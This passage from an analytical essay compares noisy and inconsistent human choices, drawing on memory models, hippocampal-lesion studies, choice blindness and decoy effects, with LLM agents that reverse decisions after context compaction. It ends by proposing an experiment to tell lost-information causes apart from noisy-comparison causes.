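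*Learning What to Want* (2015) raises another objection to accounts in which extra options gradually reveal an option's true value. The effect of extra options should wear off once people have learned this value, but experimenters can produce it repeatedly. This is less of a problem for Howes and colleagues, because in their model each calculation is noisy and the person never settles on a final value. They show that someone with noisy calculations should reverse some choices, but other processes could cause the same reversals, and they leave the mechanism open. *Noise and Bias* (2026), a talk on errors in economic decisions, proposes that people mix imprecise value maximisation with simpler shortcuts.

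### When memory is the noisy part

In the arguments so far, noise arises while people compare options, and they need only remember a running total for a few seconds. In *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2024) ask how someone should decide when memory is imprecise. According to an earlier version of the paper, they limit how much information memory can hold, measured by mutual information, and assume that the person makes the best possible use of this limited memory.

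In a simpler model, suppose someone sees one flight price each day and estimates the route's average price, which doesn't change. Each day's price differs from this average by a random error with variance 1. With perfect memory, the person would average all the prices. After 100 days, the latest price would get a weight of 1/100, and the estimate's error variance would be 0.01.

Now suppose the person remembers only yesterday's estimate, and overnight this memory picks up a random error with variance 0.5. Call the variance of the estimate's error P. In the morning, the remembered estimate has variance P + 0.5. Combining it with the new price in the best way gives a variance of

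(P + 0.5) / (P + 0.5 + 1).

In the long run, the variance is the same each day, so this must equal P, which gives P = 0.5. The remembered estimate then has the same variance as a new price, so the person should give half the weight to each. Yesterday's price gets a weight of 1/4, the price before that 1/8, and so on.

Compared with someone who has perfect memory, this person overreacts to recent prices, but they can't do better with the memory they have. Their error variance stays at 0.5 however many prices they see. A third of this comes from the memory errors, so two people who saw the same prices would still make different estimates. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues use a model with the same features to explain why people in laboratory experiments overreact to news. In their model, forecasts and actions vary randomly, beliefs have a bias that keeps fluctuating, and recent news gets too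 much weight.

As with Salant's automaton, the best rule for a limited memory depends on the order in which information arrives. But here the person knows their memory has become less precise, and can compensate by relying more on new evidence. This would not help someone who had forgotten evidence that no new price could replace.

### Choosing with a damaged hippocampus

Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain area essential for forming memories of events, offer a more direct test of whether memory loss makes choices inconsistent. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (Enkavi, Weber and colleagues, 2017) compared 31 epilepsy patients with hippocampal lesions to 30 patients whose epilepsy came from outside the temporal lobe, where the hippocampus lies, and 30 healthy people. Everyone chose between pairs of familiar candy bars and, as a control, picked the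 larger of two numbers. The table gives the average share of sets of three that formed a cycle.

| Group | Candy bars | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal lesions | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| Other epilepsy | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Healthy | 2.8% | 0.1% |

On average, patients with hippocampal lesions were about twice as inconsistent as the other groups in their choices between candy bars, but not between numbers. The medians were closer, at 4.6% for these patients and 2.7% and 2.9% for the other groups, so a few very inconsistent patients raised the average. Among the 16 patients with brain scans, those with larger lesions tended to make more inconsistent choices, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

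Enkavi and colleagues conclude that these patients had trouble retrieving the experiences and associations that people use to judge how much they like each bar. Forgetting earlier answers could also make choices inconsistent, because someone who remembers picking Snickers over Mars and Mars over Bounty can pick Snickers over Bounty just to be consistent. In that case, a longer gap between related choices should affect the patients differently from the groups with better memory. Cycles were more likely when the three choices were further apart, but the increase was about the same in all groups. In the researchers' simulations, random error that made up about 30% of each bar's perceived value produced the patients' level of inconsistency.

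Patients also took longer to choose, so carelessness is an unlikely cause. But comparing numbers was much easier than comparing candy bars, so the lesions might have affected difficult choices in general. The study counted cycles without testing for true intransitivity, so its results could reflect either a noisier ranking or a circular one.

Memory loss may affect learning as well as choice. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018), a review, describes a card game in which players must learn that some decks pay better than others. Patients with hippocampal damage didn't come to prefer any deck, even with no delay between cards. The review notes that researchers have seldom tested such patients on value-based choices, because any difference could reflect their severe memory problems instead of a problem with choosing. *The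 hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues, 2019) also links the hippocampus to the process of deciding, using brain imaging and studies of people with amnesia.

### False memories of a choice

Random forgetting scatters choices, but a false record of a choice can move them consistently in one direction. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, they handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, they created a false record of the choice by using a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

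Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their supposed choice by citing features that only the swapped-in face had, while others mentioned features of the face they had actually chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues named this effect choice blindness, and other researchers have since found it with consumer products and moral opinions.

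The participants who described the wrong face seem to have constructed a reason to match the false record the researchers had given them. Those who described the original face still partly remembered their real reasons but didn't use that memory to reject the photograph.

Poor memory alone doesn't explain why people accept the swap, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. People may also notice some swaps without reporting them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents changes in pupil size and behaviour as evidence of this. If so, the low detection rates exaggerate how often people mistake the rejected option for their own choice.

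A false record of a choice can also change what people prefer. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report that people's preference for the swapped-in option increased within seconds of the choice. This is better evidence of a change in preference than a similar increase after an ordinary choice. Suppose someone rates two faces 6 out of 10, picks one, and later rates it 7. The choice may have raised the rating, or the person may have liked that face slightly more from the start and the first rating was too crude to show it. With a swap, the person later prefers the face they rejected. Any preference the first rating missed should lower that face's later rating, so it can't explain the increase.

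The swap also separates the effect of making a choice from the effect of believing one made it. Participants' preferences moved towards the option they seemed to have chosen rather than the one they had actually chosen. This suggests that a remembered choice can affect later preferences even when the memory is false. The result doesn't show whether a choice still affects preferences after a person has completely forgotten it, especially since the measurement came only seconds later.

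To test whether choosing changes preferences, an experimenter could have people rate a set of items, choose between pairs of them and rate them again after a long delay. A memory test would separate remembered choices from forgotten ones. A control group would rate the items twice before choosing, because people may remember choices better when they felt strongly about them. If the ratings of chosen and rejected items also moved apart in this group, that change would reflect preferences that were already there. If choosing has its own effect, the ratings should move further apart in the first group. This extra change should also appear for forgotten choices, unless the effect depends on memory.

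## Whether the agents' inconsistency resembles the human kind

Someone who judges the same two job candidates twice is shown the same scores both times, so a change of mind must come from how they process those scores. An agent that chooses between two libraries before and after a compaction works from two different texts. Agents can also give different answers to the same text because of sampling noise, so the table lists inconsistency from changed text and inconsistency from sampling noise separately.

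| Property | People making noisy choices | Agents: sampling noise | Agents: information lost in compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or systematic | Mostly random, with some systematic cycles and decoy effects | Random | Both, because chance affects each summary but summarisers tend to omit the same kinds of information |
| When it occurs | At any choice | At any call to the model | Mostly after compactions |
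| Carries over to later choices | Partly, if they remember the earlier choice | Only if the choice enters the context | Yes, through the next summary |
| Shrinks with a majority vote | Yes, for the random part | Yes | Not with votes from one summary, partly with votes from several |
| Goes away when the record is restored | Only where forgetting was the cause | No | Often, but not always completely |

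*CompAct-Bench* (2026) gives evidence that the loss is partly systematic. It takes tasks that agents completed without compaction and measures how often they still succeed with it. The four best compaction methods each failed on 31.5% to 40.5% of tasks. If their failures were independent, all four would fail together on about 1% to 3% of tasks, but they did so on 7.3% of coding tasks, 15.2% of search tasks and 32.0% of workspace tasks. Within each domain, longer histories were no harder than shorter ones.

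Some of this overlap may come from tasks that an agent might fail on a second attempt even with its full history, since the benchmark includes only tasks on which the original run succeeded. But the selective loss of users' prohibitions also suggests that different summarisers tend to omit the same kinds of information.

In the AppWorld experiment by Min and colleagues, which provides the evidence on timing, blocked and failed actions rose at the first step after a compaction. The evidence on inheritance comes from ProgramBench, where summaries kept fewer of the rules as compactions accumulated.

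In the earlier example, two in ten summaries omitted the load test, and the agent picked B 26% of the time overall. If the agent votes nine times using one summary, it still picks B about 20% of the time, because a summary without the test nearly always produces a majority for B. If each vote uses a separate summary of the original history, B wins only about 6% of the time.

Restoring a record also helps people who have trouble keeping track. In Banovetz and Oprea's experiment, participants switched to better rules once a computer organised past events for them. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating the lost instruction prevented only some of the deletions, so even for agents the missing text wasn't the whole cause.

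### Where the comparison is less clear

Agents sometimes forget gradually. An agent whose whole history fits in its context window can slowly stop using a decision as more text follows it. A harness that deletes the oldest turn whenever space runs short also spreads the loss over many steps. Both resemble ordinary human forgetting more than a compaction that rewrites everything at once does.

People can also carry an error forward, as participants in the choice-blindness experiments did when they accepted the wrong photograph. An agent does something similar when it reads "database: library B" in a faulty summary and keeps using B. But some of those participants still remembered part of their original choice. After a compaction, an agent has no other record of its choice unless the harness kept recent turns or the agent can open a file.

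Copies of an agent probably also make more similar mistakes than different people do. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that people rank the attributes of options differently, which partly explains why some reverse choices more than others. Ten copies of one agent have the same weights and usually the same summarisation prompt. A programmer who asks ten copies to review the choice of library may therefore catch fewer errors than one who asks ten colleagues.

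### The same reversal rate from different causes

Suppose a person compares A and B with some noise and picks A 89% of the time. Two of their answers will differ about 20% of the time (2 × 0.89 × 0.11). Now suppose an agent picks A whenever its summary includes the load test and B whenever it doesn't, and a fifth of summaries omit the test. This agent also reverses its original choice 20% of the time.

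A third choice would distinguish the person from the agent. After switching to B, the person has an 89% chance of going back to A, while the agent will keep picking B as long as it works from the same summary.

The size of the difference between the libraries matters too. If B corrupted ten times as many records, the person would find the choice easier and pick B less often. The agent would pick B just as often as before, because its choice depends on whether the summary mentions the corruption, not on how bad it is. (A summariser might be more likely to mention severe corruption, but this would change the summary, not the way the agent reads it.)

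We therefore can't infer from similar reversal rates that agents and people reverse their choices for the same reason. To test that, we have to change something that should affect only one of the possible causes, such as the gap between the options or the contents of the record.

### Decoys and framing in language models

Researchers have tested whether language models show the same context effects that people do. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted a 1982 experiment that added a decoy to a choice between two comparable brands. The decoy was a third brand that was worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other.

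*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found an attraction effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, though an initial experiment in which GPT-4 chose between mechanical engineers found none. GPT-4 also tended to favour compromise candidates, whose qualifications lay between those of the others, but the evidence for this was weaker in GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, so these results show that language models can have context effects but not how strong the effects are in current agents.

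In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models on about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a more expensive one of higher quality. Some prompts added a cue that makes people think about enjoyment, such as buying a treat after earning a small reward. Others added a practical cue, such as making an ordinary purchase for no special reason.

All 12 models chose the expensive product more often with the enjoyment cues than with the practical cues, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. People shift in the same direction, so Sun and colleagues looked at whether the models' shift had the same cause.

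They used a theory in which people value a product as

u = α_Q q − α_P p,

where q is quality, p is price, and the two weights show how much attention each gets. Suppose a fancy jar of jam scores 30 points higher on quality and costs $4 more. With α_Q = 0.5 and α_P = 5, its quality adds 15 and its price subtracts 20, so the person buys the standard jar. If a visit to a farm shop raises α_Q to 1, the quality adds 30 and the person buys the fancy one. According to the theory, cues about enjoyment make people more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price.

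A model could make the same switch without changing either weight, for example by adding a bonus of 6 to the fancy jar. To tell whether the weights had changed, Sun and colleagues slightly varied the products' prices and quality. They could do this analysis for ten models with five kinds of cue. Only 26% of these 50 combinations showed both changes that the theory predicts, 12% showed the opposite of both, and the rest showed one but not the other.

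The models did resemble people in that cues had the largest effect when a model was otherwise undecided, which a fixed bonus wouldn't explain. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from human ones, but they didn't give people the same questions. Their predictions about people come from a theory and earlier human studies. The theory could be wrong about people, or the cues could work differently from those in the earlier studies.

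The cues may also give useful information. Someone who mentions considering an upgrade probably does want a better product, so a model that recommends one isn't necessarily being inconsistent. Sun and colleagues suggest that such inferences about users could explain why the commercial models in their sample were especially sensitive. Greater capability didn't reliably reduce the effect. Gemma 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 4B, and reasoning first increased the effect in two of four Qwen models.

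One part of the study more closely resembles an agent's memory. Before asking a neutral question, the researchers inserted eight unanswered example problems about other products. The models chose the expensive product 49% of the time when all eight examples had practical cues, and 74% of the time when all eight had enjoyment cues. A summary that kept only some of an agent's earlier tasks might therefore shift a later choice, even if it omitted no fact about the options. This is an extrapolation, because the study showed the models whole problems rather than compacted ones.

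### Testing the noise-based arguments

Tsetsos et al. and Howes et al. both argue that noisy choosers can do better by choosing inconsistently, but their arguments depend on different kinds of noise.

| Argument | What it needs | Sampling noise | Information lost in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetsos and colleagues | Noise enters after the chooser has weighted the values | Yes | No, unless the summary carries running scores |
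| Tsetsos and colleagues | Amplifying all the values is too costly | No | No, because an agent can copy exact scores |
| Howes and colleagues | The chooser makes errors in estimating value | Only if it affects the reasoning | Yes, if the summary drops figures |
| Howes and colleagues | Comparisons between options have partly separate errors | Possibly | Only if the summary keeps the rankings |

A missing load test acts like early noise, because the agent loses the information before it compares the libraries. The rule from Tsetsos and colleagues gives less weight to the weaker value, but this doesn't help against early noise and can't compensate for a missing value.

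Sampling noise comes late enough for the argument, but an agent has a simpler remedy. Suppose the model produces a single token, A or B, and A's score is higher by d. At temperature T, the probability of A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

With d = 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. Lowering the temperature amplifies every difference by the same factor and takes no extra computation, whereas Tsetsos and colleagues' argument relies on such amplification being too demanding. Users can't set the temperature of some commercial models, but a harness can still take several samples and use the majority choice.

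Neither remedy fixes a bad summary. If the summary omits the load test and d becomes −1, the same reduction in temperature lowers the chance of picking A from 27% to 2%.

Compaction can produce late noise in one case, when an agent tests the libraries one feature at a time and passes only the running score totals through each compaction. If the summariser garbles a total, the error enters after the weighting, so exaggerating the differences beforehand could protect the choice. But the summariser could also copy "A: 45, B: 40" exactly, or the harness could store the numbers itself, whereas a brain may have no easy way to preserve totals exactly.

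The argument from Howes and colleagues, that people combine noisy estimates of value with comparisons between options, fits memory loss better. In their simulations, decoy effects shrank as more comparisons went wrong. A summary that includes "B beat D on speed and memory use" but omits the measurements would keep the comparisons but make the estimates worse. An agent working from it should rely more on the comparisons, and could get better results by doing so, even though its choices would then depend on D.

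A compaction could then cause a reversal by deleting an option that nobody would choose. In the earlier example, the agent should pick B while it can see that B beats D, but it should pick A if the summary omits D as irrelevant. Both choices make the best use of what the agent can see at the time, but the agent has reversed itself without learning anything new.

Estimates and comparisons can correct each other only if they don't share all their errors. Howes and colleagues justify that assumption by noting that people may make the two observations at different times or from different input. But an agent may get both from the same summary. If the summary wrongly reports that B is slow, then B's estimated value and its rank on speed will both be too low, and neither can correct the other.

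The decoy effect also depends on how the options' prizes and probabilities vary together. In the simulations, it weakened and then reversed when a gamble's prize was almost perfectly negatively correlated with its probability of winning.

Some models show context effects at temperature zero, as in most of Sun and colleagues' tests, which rules out deliberate randomness but doesn't refute the argument. A model that always misjudges a product in the same way still has an imperfect estimate, and other information could help if the model can't detect the direction of its error. The experiments can't show whether models use that information well, because they measure how choices shift without comparing those choices to a known best one.

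### Reading a summary and writing one

Even noise that affects only the evidence can make inconsistent choices optimal. Woodford points out that noisy memories of individual features can bias the estimate of an option's total value, even when the chooser makes the best use of those memories. Suppose libraries A and B have these scores, and the average library scores 50 on each feature.

| | Speed | Reliability | Total |
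|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Library B | 80 | 40 | 120 |

One summary preserves the reliability scores exactly but describes speed only vaguely. A sensible reader will assume that each speed is closer to average than the summary suggests. If the agent moves its speed estimates halfway to the average of 50, speed and reliability add up to 45 + 80 = 125 for A and 65 + 40 = 105 for B, so it picks A. If the next summary instead preserves speed and makes reliability vague, the totals are 40 + 65 = 105 for A and 80 + 45 = 125 for B, so the agent switches to B even though it read both summaries as well as it could.

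This is a good defence of how the agent reads a summary. It doesn't defend the summariser, which might have kept all four numbers.

The best argument for accepting some loss is that every chooser with limited memory must lose some information. *Rational inattention in mice* assumes that all organisms have a limited metabolic budget and therefore can't process every signal precisely. Howes and colleagues cite studies that found decoy effects in birds, bees and even amoeba-like organisms. Agents are limited by tokens rather than energy, but they face the same problem of deciding what to keep.

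For example, suppose a summary has room for only one of two records. The agent has a 10% chance of needing the load test again, and would take 40 extra steps without it. It has a 50% chance of needing the rule for naming tables, but would take only 2 extra steps without it. Losing the load test therefore adds an average of 4 steps and losing the naming rule adds 1, so the summariser should keep the load test. The agent may later change how it names tables, even though the summary was the best available.

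For some tasks, no short summary is good enough. Salle and colleagues cite results for a compacting agent built on GPT-5, which scored 70.5 on a web-search benchmark but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

Losing text can also be useful. Anthropic reported that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a study by Kang and colleagues in which removing distracting context improved small models' performance by up to 46%, though the study didn't include a coding benchmark. These gains support selective forgetting, but they don't show that forgetting the reason for a decision helps.

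One objection to this argument is that a computer, unlike a brain, can keep an exact transcript of its past and attach it to the next decision. At about four characters per token, a history of 800,000 tokens takes up only around 3 megabytes, so whoever designed the harness chose to let the agent lose "B corrupts records under load".

Current compaction also seems to fall well short of what is possible within its size limit. Tirmazi and colleagues put a list of 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that they would ask only whether particular items were on the list. They compared its output with a Bloom filter, a data structure made for such questions. For each stored item, the filter sets a few positions in a row of bits to 1. To look up an item, it checks that item's positions, and if any is still 0, the item isn't on the list. With ten bits per item, or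 about 19 kilobytes, a Bloom filter accepts about 1% of items that aren't on the list and never rejects one that is.

Given the same amount of space as a Bloom filter, the compaction service did little better than random guessing, and a control experiment showed that its errors came from lost information. The task is artificial, though, because a software project seldom needs a list of 15,000 unrelated items, and a language model can't easily read a Bloom filter without running code. The result shows that an existing summary may not be the best one of its size, but it doesn't show how much better a summary of decisions could be.

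Defenders of forgetting can reply that an agent has to read a record as well as store it. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that each new token takes more computation to generate when the context is longer. Compacting earlier keeps the context small, but the agent has to wait for more summaries and risks losing more information. Even if computing power is cheap, the parts of a long context compete for the model's attention.

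This reply is a better reason to drop a long log than to drop its conclusion. At the price Tirmazi and colleagues use, $10 per million input tokens, reading an 800,000-token history costs $8 per call without caching. A 20-token entry recording which library the agent chose and why costs 20 cents over a thousand calls. A thousand such entries would cost 20 cents per call, and some would distract the agent, so a very long project would still need to select among them. But selecting among short decision records is much less restrictive than fitting the whole history into a summary.

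The general claim that limited memory makes some inconsistency worthwhile also applies to agents, but it isn't enough to justify any particular reversal. That would require showing that keeping the missing information would have displaced something more useful or made the agent too slow.

Because a summary doesn't record what the summariser left out, agents may also fail to allow for the missing information, as people sometimes fail to allow for their own noise.

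### Are agents stable enough to compare?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that we shouldn't treat language-model agents as normal agents. The underlying model keeps no state between calls, can answer the same prompt differently, may react strongly to small changes in wording, and deals with the world only through text. They argue that these traits, which they call pathologies, make it hard to say when we are dealing with the same agent.

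Perrier and Bennett expect an agent to be distinguishable from its surroundings, to remain recognisable within and across sessions, and to act in line with its goals. A harness can help by supplying earlier text, but they consider external memory just another form of context. If someone shortens or changes that context, the agent can lose or reverse its earlier decisions. They argue that tools and planning modules reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because the model still has to interpret their output as text.

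Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies change too, yet we still call them agents. They reply that a person continues to exist regardless of how anyone describes them, a company continues through reliable legal practices, and an ordinary computer program continues through its code. A language-model agent has no comparable foundation, they argue, because its apparent identity depends on the text it receives.

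This reply is about what makes something the same agent, not whether it chooses consistently. Patients with hippocampal damage remain the same people, yet they were less consistent in choosing between candy bars. A company also depends on its records more than the reply suggests. If the minutes of a meeting disappear and the staff leave, the company may reopen the decision it made there. And if reliable legal practices can give a company continuity, a harness that reliably keeps and shows a decision log might give an agent something similar.

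Perrier and Bennett also conjecture that an agent's stability trades off against its flexibility. Wang and colleagues found that a separate list of constraints made compliance much more common without changing the model, which is evidence against a steep trade-off in at least one case. But that test covered only a few kinds of instruction, and Perrier and Bennett accept that the effect of these traits is largely an empirical question. They want developers to measure an agent's stability before, during and after deployment.

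### An experiment that could decide it

A better test would use choices with known values and give agents and people comparable losses of memory. Suppose each history contains ten test scores for two invented suppliers, scattered through 100,000 tokens of other work. The supplier with the higher total is better. The agent chooses a supplier after the last score, does some unrelated work and chooses again. The experimenter varies the gap between the totals from a near-tie to an obvious difference.

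At the second choice, copies of the agent would work from different contexts:

| Context | Answers per history |
|---|---|
| Full history | 200 |
| Truncated history | 200 |
| Summary | 10 summaries × 20 answers |
| The same summaries with the test results added back | 10 summaries × 20 answers |
| Full history without the test results | 200 |

With 50 histories, the experiment would produce 50,000 short answers. The first choice should be included in every context or omitted from all of them, since a model tends to keep its earlier answer when that answer is in the context. Running the experiment at two temperatures would show how much sampling noise contributes to the inconsistency.

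Wang and colleagues used a similar set of contexts to calculate what they call effective retention. Adapted to this experiment, it is

(c_summary − c_without) / (c_restored − c_without),

where c is the share of correct choices in each context. It equals 1 if the summary is as useful as one with the evidence added back, and 0 if it is no better than having no evidence. With the compliance rates from their tool-use test, this gives (59 − 46)/(98 − 46), or 25%. The full history scores only 37% on the same scale, because the model made poor use of the distant instruction.

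People can't read 100,000 tokens in a normal laboratory session, and the same number of words wouldn't load their memory as it does an agent's. The experimenter could instead adjust the length of the material until people and agents answer the same share of factual questions about it, say 70%. Some people could consult all the pages, some would get only the last few, and others would get short notes written by another participant. Twenty people reading the same notes would correspond to twenty agent answers based on one summary.

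These readers should not have seen the material before, because someone who had already made the first choice would remember more than the notes contain. A separate group could make both choices, which would show how much their own memory adds. The suppliers and their scores should also be new, so that the models can't have seen the choices in training. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) took this precaution when it tested whether models could predict individual people's decoy effects.

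Different causes of inconsistency predict different results:

| Change | If noisy comparison causes reversals | If lost information causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the gap between suppliers | Fewer reversals | Little change where the summary omits the gap |
| Take a majority vote from one summary | Fewer reversals | Little change |
| Switch to another summary of the same history | Little change | Different choices |
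| Add the test results back | Little change | Fewer reversals |

If people and agents responded similarly to all four changes, that would be much better evidence of a shared kind of cause than a matching reversal rate. It still wouldn't show that brains and language models process the options the same way.

The experimenter could separately test whether the inconsistency improves an agent's earnings by comparing them with those of a simple program. The program would read the scores in each summary, fill in the average for any that are missing and pick the supplier with the higher total. It would reverse some choices too, because the summaries differ. If an agent reversed itself more often than the program but also chose the better supplier more often, its way of reading summaries might be a good response to noise. If it chose worse, the noise-based defence would fail for that agent.

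To judge the summariser, the experimenter would compare its summaries with others of the same length that list the test scores first. If the other summaries led to better choices without making the agent worse at the rest of its work, the token limit would not justify the loss of information in the original ones.

Two additions to the experiment would test the human theories directly. The first is to add errors either to individual scores or to running totals, since Tsetsos and colleagues' rule should help only with errors in the totals. The second is to add a third supplier and keep either exact scores or only rankings in the summary. If Howes and colleagues are right, the third supplier should affect choices more when the exact scores are missing, and choosers who take it into account should pick the better supplier more often.
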